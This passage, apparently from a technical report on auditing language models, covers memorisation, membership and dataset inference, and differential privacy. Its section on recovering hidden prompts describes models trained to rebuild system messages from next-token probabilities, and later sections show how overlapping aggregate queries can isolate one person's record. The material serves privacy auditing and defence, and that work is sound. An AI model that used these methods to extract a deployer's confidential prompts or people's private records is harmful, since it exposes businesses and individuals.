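One passage whose tokens all rank first is enough to make b 0 for the whole collection, so the share of passages below a given b is often more informative. For b = 32, or about 4.3 billion queries, that share was 20 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of book texts. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid word-for-word copying reduced the share to 0.4 percent, and also restricting the interface reduced it to 0.03 percent.

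The method can also give a low b to text that the model never saw, if the text is easy to predict. The method still suits a publisher who objects to any copy, whatever its cause. To show that a model was trained on a passage, an auditor still needs the comparison with unseen text.

### Why privacy guarantees do not settle the risk

Developers often cite differential privacy and low success rates for membership inference as evidence that a model protects its training data. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the model's behaviour, and membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data. Both kinds of evidence concern the difference that one record makes, but extraction depends on how likely the model is overall to produce the passage.

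Suppose a model would produce a famous line with probability 0.5 even if it had not been trained on a particular document that quotes it. A guarantee that this document can raise the probability by at most 10 percent still allows a probability of 0.55, so the line can appear in about half of the answers. Conversely, training might raise a passage's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. That increase is easy to detect, but extracting the passage still takes about a million tries.

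Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that neither kind of protection implies the other. Their proof compares upper limits on what attackers could achieve, so it shows that a privacy guarantee does not rule out extraction, but it does not show that a given model will leak. The guarantee limits extraction least for text that is already likely to appear. A random ten-digit number has a one in 10 billion chance of appearing by luck, so a guarantee that allows at most a tenfold increase keeps that chance at or below one in a billion. Differential privacy can therefore protect a rare personal detail well but do little to prevent extraction of a well-known book.

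### Recovering hidden prompts

A model can also leak the text it is processing. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues replaced single words in Wikipedia texts with synonyms and found that each change still affected the next-token probabilities up to 100 tokens later. Most of the effect was on the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which rarely appear in text-only answers.

The team trained a second model, with 222 million weights, to exploit these traces. Its training data paired each of 2.33 million prompts with the probabilities that Llama-2 7B gave for the next token. The second model received all 32,000 probabilities, divided into 42 pieces, and learned to write out the prompt, up to 64 tokens.

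A model trained to recover prompts reproduced 27 percent of new prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B and 23 percent from the chat version. It recovered between 6 and 11 percent on programming tasks and a set of Anthropic conversations, which differed more from its training prompts. Asking Llama-2 to reveal its prompt worked better than this method on the base version, where the best wording recovered 36.5 percent, but never produced an exact copy from the chat version. A similar recovery model that saw only written answers recovered no prompts exactly, though it got many of the words right.

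*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method that recovers hidden prompts from the model's next-token probabilities at several steps of the answer. Because a model's logits lie in a small subspace, the method can compress 32,000 probabilities without loss to about 4,096 numbers for a model with that hidden dimension, which leaves room to include more steps. It recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts exactly as earlier methods did, and in one case the exact recovery rate rose from 17 to 60 percent. The method also performed well on hidden system messages, which are harder to recover.

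An auditor with full log-probabilities for a finished product might therefore learn the prompt of the business that built it. The developer can avoid this by testing the model without that prompt or by asking the business for permission. If an auditor deletes confidential prompts from a log but keeps the full log-probabilities, someone may also be able to reconstruct those prompts.

### Storing and reporting what an audit finds

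An audit for memorisation succeeds when the model produces text that someone wants to protect, so the audit's records can become as sensitive as the training data. Auditors can partly avoid this for text they already hold, such as a book, by calculating q from log-probabilities and storing only the result. This is harder when they are searching for unknown personal data, because they have to collect the model's answers and check what they contain.

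Ahmed and colleagues offer one model for publication. They reported rates, lengths and two short samples from copyrighted books, and released full comparisons only for two books in the public domain. Each kind of result still reveals something:

| Reported result | What readers can still learn |
|---|---|
| Rate over a large collection | Roughly how much the model memorises, but almost nothing about a single text |
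| Rate for one book or person | That the text was probably in the training data |
| Length of the longest match | Whether coincidence is plausible, and how much text one attack might yield |
| Positions of the matches | Which parts of a work are easiest to extract |
| Number of tries needed | Which texts are cheap to extract |
| Hash of the extracted text | Whether a guess at the text is correct |

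Extraction rates can reveal whether a model memorised a particular record when the groups are small or overlap. If an auditor reports extracting 12 of 100 customer records, then 11 of 99 after one customer withdraws, readers can work out that the model had memorised that customer's record.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the code. An auditor can therefore release the hash of an extracted passage instead of the passage itself, and a publisher can use it to check whether the passage came from its book. This only works for exact copies, because changing one letter gives a completely different code.

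Hashes also protect short secrets poorly. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within hours and look for a match. If the calculation includes a secret key, only someone with the key can test guesses. The auditor could give the key to a regulator or keep it for a later dispute, but whoever holds it can still test all 10 billion numbers.

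## Testing whether given data was used in training

A model can retain traces of its training data without reproducing any of it. Membership inference uses these traces to test whether a given record, such as an email or a photograph, was in the training data. Unlike extraction, it requires the auditor to have the record already. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers they had trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so learning that a person's record was in it would reveal that the person had been in hospital.

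### Scoring one record

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so its loss tends to be lower on them than on similar texts it was not trained on. The loss is the average of −log P over a text's tokens, and distillation minimises the sum of the same quantity.

The simplest test calculates the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold. But a common phrase has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and a list of serial numbers may have a high loss even if the model did.

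In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed that a test's average accuracy can be misleading. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and used the other half as non-members. The loss test, which treats low loss as evidence of membership, classified about 60 percent of the images correctly. Among the 1 percent with the lowest loss, where that evidence should have been strongest, it was right only 48 percent of the time. It was always right among the 1 percent with the highest loss, so it could rule images out but could not reliably identify members.

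Their likelihood-ratio attack instead estimates what scores to expect for each individual record. The attacker trains reference models, for example 256 of them, on random halves of a data collection similar to the target model's. Each record is then in the training data of 128 reference models and absent from that of the other 128. The attacker computes the record's score on every reference model and fits a normal distribution to each of the two groups. The last step is to compute the record's score s on the target model and compare the two distributions at that point:

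Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

For images, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose the scores average 3 for reference models trained on the record and 1 for those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model's score is 2.8, Λ is about 5, so this score is about five times as likely if the target was trained on the record as if it was not.

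A version that takes less computation uses only reference models that did not train on the record, so the attacker can prepare them before knowing which records to test. The attacker then calculates how often such a model would score at least as high as the target, which is 3.6 percent of the time in this example.

According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), attacks that use only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as those that also use its weights. This is because the loss is the strongest single predictor of membership, as earlier research found. The paper also found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on unseen data and its loss on training data. A developer can use this ratio to monitor the risk without running an attack.

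### Why false positives matter most

The true-positive rate is the share of members that a test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. With a true-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the test flags 100 members and 990 non-members, so most of the flagged records were not in the training data. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of wrongly flagged records to 99.

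Average accuracy hides this problem. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 percent of the time for everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to privacy. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The table gives their results for two image collections and for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. In the table, accuracy assumes equal numbers of members and non-members, and "members found" is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

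| Training data | Loss test: accuracy | Loss test: members found | Likelihood ratio: accuracy | Likelihood ratio: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

The WikiText model was a small language model trained with 20 passes over the same half million sentences. Developers usually train large language models on far more text and use most of it only about once, so each passage leaves a much weaker trace in the model.

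### Results on large language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* One test used the model's loss alone, and others adjusted it for how predictable the text is, such as by subtracting another model's loss or dividing by the text's compressed size. They measured success mainly by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a mixture of texts from the Pile, the public collection used to train Pythia, the best test reached 0.558 against the largest model. The only texts on which any test exceeded 0.6 were program code from GitHub.

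One reason is that new text repeats much of what is already in the training data. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia texts also appeared in the Pile, as did 76.9 percent of those in GitHub code. Conversely, when Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in a training text, the tests confidently classified it as a non-member, though such a text could still contain the same private information. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes both problems, and the difficulty of finding suitable data for reference models, as continuing obstacles.

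These five tests were relatively weak, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models. When the target models trained once on an amount of text typical for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights and was 0.553 for the largest model, but it did not fall steadily with size.

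Training on the same data repeatedly made it much easier to detect. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the training data to 0.797 after ten. Texts that a developer uses several times, or that appear in many copies on the web, are therefore probably easier to detect.

Hayes and colleagues also trained a model with 302 million weights 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random order of training. The AUC was stable at about 0.75 across the 127 versions, but at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the decisions for 18 percent of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. An auditor who tests only one version could correctly identify such a member by luck and be unable to tell.

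No auditor could realistically train 128 reference versions of a leading model. For models of the sizes tested, the results indicate roughly the most that tests needing less computing could achieve. They are less informative about the largest commercial models, because the researchers found no simple relationship between size and risk.

### Comparison texts of a different age

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for language models. Hayes and colleagues note that these studies used texts written after the model's training data ended as their non-members. Such texts also differ from the members in other ways, such as mentioning later events.

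*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined one such benchmark, which compared older Wikipedia articles with articles from after the start of 2023. Min-K% Prob, a test that scores a text using only its least likely tokens, had an AUC of about 0.7 on this benchmark. On Wikipedia texts from the Pile's training and held-out sets, its AUC was close to 0.5. Maini and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's supposed members with held-out texts that Pythia had never trained on. The AUC was still 0.7, so the test was detecting the texts' age rather than whether the model had trained on them.

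*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion with simple classifiers that reliably separated members from non-members in published benchmarks without access to the model. Auditors can run the same check on their own comparison texts. If a classifier can distinguish those texts from the suspect texts without the model, a difference in loss is weak evidence of training use.

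### Testing a whole collection

An author usually wants to know whether a developer used a body of work rather than a particular sentence. Dataset inference combines many weak scores into one statistical test of the whole collection. *Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced the method as a way to show that someone had stolen a model or its training data. The paper proved for a simple linear model that membership inference becomes less effective as the training set grows, while dataset inference does not. On image classifiers, dataset inference detected theft with over 99 percent confidence from as few as 50 private records.

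Maini and colleagues adapted the method to language models. The author provides published texts that the developer may have used and comparison texts that it could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party splits each collection into parts A and B and computes 52 membership scores for every text. Because different scores work for different kinds of text, the third party uses the A parts to train a linear model that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two collections. It then uses this model to combine the scores of each text in the B parts into one score, and compares the two collections' average scores with a t-test. Using separate parts keeps chance patterns in A from counting as evidence.

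The procedure repeats this with ten random divisions and combines the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_10)

This is a demanding rule. If all ten p-values are 0.02, for example, the combined value is 0.18.

On the largest Pythia model, the method gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 sections of the Pile, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When both collections came from the held-out data, the p-value was never below 0.1. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the sections, and 1,000 were enough for all. The conditions were favourable because the Pile provided well-matched comparison texts. A threshold of 0.1 would be too lenient for a serious accusation.

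A simplified example shows why a collection is so much easier to test than a single record. Suppose training shifts the average score by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the auditor has 5,000 suspect records and 5,000 comparison records. If the scores are independent, then

z = 0.05 / √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5

The one-sided p-value is about 0.006. For a single record with normally distributed scores, the best threshold would flag about 51 percent of members and 49 percent of non-members, for an accuracy of 51 percent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test would find only 0.12 percent of members.

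If the developer used only half of the suspect records, the average shift would be half as large and z would fall to 1.25. Partial use is also a problem for the version of the method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), which needs only written answers but fails if the developer used fewer than half of the records.

The original method needs the model's loss, which most commercial interfaces no longer reveal. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its answers to the rest change. The answers change more if the model originally trained on the collection. An auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, but doesn't need its loss or log-probabilities.

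### Why a low p-value may not prove training use

The z of 2.5 is convincing only if the two collections would have had the same average score without training. A difference in style that shifted the average by 0.05 standard deviations would also produce a z of 2.5. Testing more records would make the problem worse, because with 20,000 in each collection the same difference in style would produce a z of 5.

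*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that poorly matched comparison texts are not the only problem. The false-positive rate that matters is the probability that a model trained without the suspect data would still give a positive result. To measure it, an auditor would have to train many such models, but the full training data of commercial models is secret and retraining them would be too expensive.

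Testing other records on the same model does not answer this question. Suppose that, by chance, half of all models trained without a certain text have a loss of 0 on it, while their loss on every comparison text is 1. The test's actual false-positive rate for that text is 50 percent, but an auditor who checked the comparison texts would estimate it at zero. The coin-flip decisions that Hayes and colleagues found suggest that chance in training has a similar, though less extreme, effect in practice.

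Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff makes their ages similar. But Zhang and colleagues point out that reported cutoff dates can be wrong, and that a developer may have collected texts from a source long before the cutoff. In that case, neither group was in the training data, even if the developer used older texts from the same source.

Unpublished drafts have a different weakness as a comparison, because the final version is usually better written and its publication can influence other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose at random between the names "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because Wikipedia contains articles about Harry Potter.

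The argument is strongest when an outsider accuses an uncooperative developer. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes such accusations, which the model's owner may contest, from tests the owner runs before release to measure its own privacy risk. If the developer gave an auditor a complete copy of the training data, the auditor could search it directly for the suspect texts.

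### Building a valid comparison

The most reliable solution is to choose something at random before the developer collects its data. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article, hidden in the page's code where readers are unlikely to see it. Researchers call such a marker a canary. Later, an auditor can compare the model's loss on the published number with its loss on others that the publisher could equally well have chosen. If there are N possible canaries and the auditor requires the real one to rank among the k lowest in loss, then

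false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Zhang and colleagues prove this for a canary chosen uniformly at random and independently of the model. A model that was not trained on the canary is no more likely to give the lowest loss to the real number than to any of the alternatives, whatever its architecture or the rest of its training data. If an auditor compares the real number with 999 others and infers training only when the real number has the lowest loss, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1 percent.

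The bound limits only false accusations. A model may train on a canary once and retain no measurable trace of it, so a poor rank does not show that the developer did not train on the article. Canaries also cannot be used to test articles that are already online, and a developer could filter out text that looks random.

A publisher can also hide a random pattern in the text itself, as developers do against distillation. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that such a pattern is detectable when only 5 percent of the training text carries it, though the patterns in the distillation benchmark rarely survived training. They also accept the extraction of long word-for-word passages as evidence.

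Randomly holding out data can help auditors test whether a whole collection was used in training. For example, the makers of a test for AI models could write 10,000 questions, publish a random 5,000 and keep the rest secret. If a model later has a clearly lower loss on the published half, a difference in style or difficulty is an unlikely explanation. However, the model may have learned from websites that discuss the published questions, rather than from the questions themselves. This hardly matters to an auditor checking whether test scores are inflated, because answers learned from a forum inflate them too. It matters more in a copyright dispute about whether the developer copied the questions themselves.

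For works already in print, an auditor might use another language model to write comparison texts in the same style. But model-written text may be easier or harder to predict than human writing, which would bias the result. The auditor could test for this bias by repeating the comparison on a model that finished training before the works appeared. If the same difference shows up there, training on the works cannot be the cause. This check is useful, but it doesn't provide a guarantee as canaries do, because the two models may differ in how well they predict synthetic text.

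### Evidence for the auditor and disclosure for others

A finding that particular data was used in training can be both evidence of wrongdoing and a breach of privacy. An auditor may use it to show that a developer trained on a copyrighted work, on the questions of a public benchmark or on data it had promised not to use. A competitor can use it to learn which sources the developer selected. If the data comes from patients at one clinic, the finding may also reveal something about each of them.

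A result for a whole collection can reveal more about a person than the score of that person's own record. In the example with 5,000 records, a single score is barely better than a guess. But if the collection test is positive and the developer probably used either all the records or none, anyone who knows that a person is in the collection can conclude that the model was probably trained on that person's data, even if the individual scores are hidden.

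The developer could run the test itself and release results at different levels of detail:

| Released result | Use to the auditor | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every record | The auditor can look for errors and try other comparison texts | Which records stand out, possibly including those of identifiable people |
| A p-value for the collection | The auditor learns how strong the evidence is but cannot check its basis | Whether the developer probably used the source |
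| A verdict | The auditor learns only whether the evidence passed an agreed threshold | The same conclusion, without its strength |

Record scores reveal the most about unusual records, which can leave strong traces in the model even when the average record does not. Record scores also give the auditor the best chance to notice that the tested texts and the comparison texts differ in age or style. An auditor who receives only a p-value or a verdict has to check the comparison texts before the test or rely on the developer's choice of them.

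A negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not use the data. If the test requires a p-value below 0.01, a collection with an expected z-score of 2.5 will fail to reach that threshold about 43 percent of the time. An auditor who wants to support a claim of non-use should report how large a shift the test could have detected.

### Isolating one record with overlapping collections

Averages and p-values allow the same kind of subtraction as the overlapping extraction rates described earlier. Suppose a developer lets the auditor choose the collections and returns only the average loss. For 5,000 records the average is 2.79962, and for the same collection without one person's record it is 2.80000. The auditor can then calculate that record's loss:

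5,000 × 2.79962 − 4,999 × 2.80000 = 0.9

This loss is far below the average of the others. The auditor would still have to compare it with the loss expected if the data had not been used in training, but now knows as much as if the developer had released the score.

A p-value can reveal almost as much, because an auditor can convert it back into z. In the earlier example, removing a record that lies three standard deviations from the average in the direction of membership lowers z from 2.50 to 2.47 and raises the p-value from 0.0062 to 0.0068. An auditor who knows the other quantities in the formula can estimate the record's score from this difference. Dataset inference with new random divisions for each test would make the calculation harder, because the divisions would also change the p-value.

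Even yes-or-no verdicts on a collection can leak a single record's score if the test always gives the same collection the same verdict. The auditor starts with a collection of 5,000 records that gets a yes and replaces some of them with newly written texts that cannot have been in the training data. Binary search takes about 13 verdicts to find a point where replacing one more record changes the verdict to no. The auditor then puts the target record into the collection that got a no, replacing another record. If the verdict changes back to yes, the target's score is stronger evidence of membership than the replaced record's score.

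A minimum collection size does not prevent any of these attacks, because every collection can contain thousands of records. Refusing pairs of nearly identical collections is not enough either. An auditor could request the average score for one group of 2,500 records, for a separate group of 2,500, and for both groups together with the target record. No two of these collections are nearly identical, but the auditor can multiply each average by its number of records to get three totals, then subtract the first two from the third to get the target's score.

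Developers and auditors can reduce the risk by agreeing on a few fixed collections before testing. Rounding helps with accidental leaks, since both p-values in the example would be 0.01 to two decimal places. But an auditor who can add or remove records could move a collection to the edge between two rounded values and use the rounded result like a verdict. Random noise large enough to hide one record's contribution avoids this weakness, and differential privacy specifies how much noise each result needs.

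## How differential privacy limits what answers reveal about single records

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces an answer, not of the answer itself. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. A procedure M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs.

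M might calculate a failure rate or train a language model. Suppose it calculates a failure rate, and S contains every rate above 3 percent. When a patient's record is in the data, the published rate has a 0.20 probability of exceeding 3 percent. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probability without that record must be between about 0.18 and 0.22. Someone who sees the rate therefore learns very little about the patient, whatever else they know.

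The privacy budget ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities at about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 22,000 for ε = 10. The second parameter, δ, allows for rare outputs that exceed this limit. It must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, publishing one whole record chosen at random would count as differentially private, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Later calculations on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the data again. If a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the guarantee holds no matter how many queries an auditor makes, even if the auditor also reads the activations or the weights.

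### What counts as one record

A record can be a training example, a document or everything that came from one person, and the same ε means something different in each case. Changing k records instead of one multiplies ε by k. If a developer protects each email at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for someone who wrote 300 of the emails is ε = 30, which is practically no protection.

Google trained VaultGemma, an open language model, with differential privacy that protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. For a sequence with seven copies, the model's ε of 2 becomes 14, which raises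 e^ε to about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, say that protecting whole users would be better wherever the developer knows which data belong to which user.

Some data releases compromise between protecting single actions and protecting everything a user did. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes one that protected single actions, with ε chosen so that 99 percent of users had a set level of protection for all their actions, while the most active 1 percent had less. An auditor who publishes statistics on chat logs must similarly choose whether to protect single messages, conversations or users.

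### A limit on every membership test

If S is the set of outputs for which a membership test says "this record was in the data", the definition becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The same inequality applies to the records that the test rejects, which adds a second limit. The table combines both limits, with δ set to zero. The last column applies when there are equal numbers of members and non-members.

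| ε | Most members a test can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4 percent of members at this false-positive rate. A guarantee of ε = 2 would have ruled out that result, but ε = 8 rules out almost nothing. These limits hold even for an attacker who has the weights and knows every other record, and real attacks usually identify far fewer members than the limits allow.

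A similar limit applies to guessing what a record contains. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the measure of extraction risk for interfaces, cite this bound:

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Here p₀ is the chance of guessing the content without the model, and p₁ is the chance with it. At ε = 2, a one-in-1,000 chance can rise to at most about one in 136, and a 50 percent chance to at most about 88 percent.

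### Where the noise enters

A developer can add the noise during training. In ordinary training, the software calculates how each example in a batch should change the weights, then averages the results. The private version first clips each example's contribution, shrinking it if it exceeds a maximum size C. It then sums the clipped contributions and adds random noise in proportion to C before averaging. No example can move the sum by more than C, so the noise can mask its presence.

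Noise can also be added to each prediction. Suppose a hospital divides its records among 200 models, so that each record influences only one model, and the models vote on a new scan. Changing one record can change at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 20 to each count gives ε = 0.1 per prediction. The probability of Laplace noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, so this noise reverses a vote of 150 to 50 about 1 percent of the time and a vote of 105 to 95 about 38 percent of the time. A language model makes one prediction per token, so simple addition would give ε = 50 for a reply of 500 tokens.

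The third option is to leave the model alone and add noise to the statistics that an audit publishes.

| Where the noise goes | Whose records it protects | From whom | What uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | People in the training data | Anyone who queries or holds the finished model | Training steps, but no later queries |
| Each prediction | People in the training data | Users who see the answers, but not someone who holds the separate models | Every answer |
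| Published statistics | People whose records the audit examined | Readers of the report, but not the auditor who handled the records | Every statistic |

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticises private training for defending against someone who holds the weights, when a deployed model exposes only its outputs. This may well be more protection than is needed against ordinary customers. But some auditors see activations or weights, and noise in the answers would not protect the training data from them.

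### The price of a published rate

Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 user conversations and publishes the share in which the model revealed personal data. Replacing one conversation changes this rate by at most 1/10,000, or 0.0001. The Laplace method divides this largest possible change by ε to get the scale of the noise:

scale = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

The noise changes the rate by 0.1 percentage points on average, and by at most 0.3 points 95 percent of the time. A true rate of 3 percent would usually be reported as between 2.7 and 3.3 percent. This loss of accuracy is small, given that sampling 10,000 conversations already makes a rate of 3 percent uncertain by about 0.17 points (one standard error).

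The method also stops the subtraction attack on average losses. In the earlier example, the average loss for 5,000 records changed by 0.00038 when the auditor removed one person's record. If the developer caps each loss at 10, one record can change the average by at most 0.002. Setting ε = 0.1 then requires noise with a scale of 0.02, about 50 times the change the auditor was looking for.

However, an audit rarely publishes just one number. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, note that most research on private algorithms considers a single, unchanging database that is subject to many analyses. Under simple addition, 100 rates at ε = 0.1 cost a total of ε = 10. The advanced composition theorem gives a better figure for k answers, in return for a small δ:

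ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in a million, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, which add up to about 6.3. This is lower than simple addition gives, because some answers are evidence that a person is in the data and others are evidence against it, so they partly cancel out. The δ covers the unlikely case in which nearly all the answers are evidence for the same conclusion. For fewer than 35 answers at these settings, simple addition gives the lower total.

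Even the better figure, ε = 6.3, is a weak guarantee, because a membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could still find about 54 percent of the members. To keep the total ε at 1 for all 100 rates, the auditor would need noise with a scale of one percentage point per rate if the ε values are simply added, or about half a point under advanced composition.

### Reconstructing records from many answers

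Exact statistics can reveal every record behind them, even if each statistic covers a large group. Suppose a report counts how many users told a chatbot about self-harm. If it gives a count of one for users A and B together, and two for B and C, readers can work out that B and C did and A did not. With thousands of users, the same calculation is a system of linear equations, with one unknown per user and one equation per published count.

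In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the counts do not prevent an attacker from reconstructing most people's values. Suppose each answer is wrong by at most E people, and an attacker can ask about every possible group. The attacker searches for a list of yes-or-no values, one per person, whose counts are all within E of the answers. The people this list wrongly marks "yes" form a group whose true count is zero, while the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people "no", so it is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker would get at least 9,960 right.

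Asking about all 2ⁿ possible groups of n people is infeasible, but Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical method that uses on the order of n × (log n)² randomly chosen groups. It works if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. In the audit example, noise with a scale of 0.001 amounts to about 10 people, so it would not protect against an attacker who could ask enough questions. The ε values of the individual answers would already add up to 1,000 after 10,000 answers.

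A printed report with 50 percentages is far from this limit. A website that lets readers filter the results by age, country, language and date could come much closer. Rounding to the nearest percent would not reliably help, because it changes a count by at most 50 people in 10,000. Any system that answers enough questions about the same records has to add more noise to each answer or eventually stop answering.

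### What private training costs a language model

VaultGemma has about one billion weights, and Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, each with a batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the largest contribution one sequence could make. So little noise was enough because each sequence had about a one-in-25,000 chance of entering a given batch, and outsiders could not tell which batches it had entered. The large batches also kept the noise from obscuring what the sequences had in common. Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would use without differential privacy.

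The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
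| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the model about five years behind models without such protection. Gemma 3 is also newer, so some of the gap may have other causes. The training method also limits input length. Google's *vaultgemma-1b* page gives a maximum of 1,024 tokens, which would rule out many of the long tasks that auditors now use.

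The largest relative loss was in general knowledge, and later tests showed a similar weakness. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles and used another model to check each claim against the original. On recent science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct on average, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although its training ended before those articles existed. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data as VaultGemma, scored 50.3 percent.

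A guarantee for single sequences should protect facts that appear in only one sequence. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn such facts, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences. The guarantee therefore does not cover a private matter that many web pages repeat.

Ramesh and colleagues tried to measure how often a fact has to recur before a model learns it. They trained the small model GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none. These numbers probably don't apply to large models, since noise matters more when the training set is tiny. VaultGemma, for example, learned facts at ε = 2.

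Applying differential privacy only in fine-tuning takes less computation than applying it throughout training, but it leaves the earlier training data unprotected. It can also reduce accuracy in a way that auditors would miss if they checked only ordinary measurements such as average loss. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on new articles about AI, 37.7 percent of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. On their science articles, the private version at ε = 16 often had a lower average loss than the non-private version but made fewer correct claims.

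Google ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on VaultGemma with roughly one million training passages. The model reproduced none of them, even when Google counted copies with up to 10 percent of the text changed. All the earlier Gemma models showed some memorisation. If the million passages were a random sample, the true memorisation rate is very likely below 3 in a million, though that could still mean tens of thousands of memorised sequences in a dataset of nearly 13 billion.

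These results are for a very small model by current standards. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), Google was still using VaultGemma as its example of private training at production scale. Neither that talk nor the study by Ramesh and colleagues includes measurements for a model near the size of a leading commercial one.

### Testing a claimed epsilon

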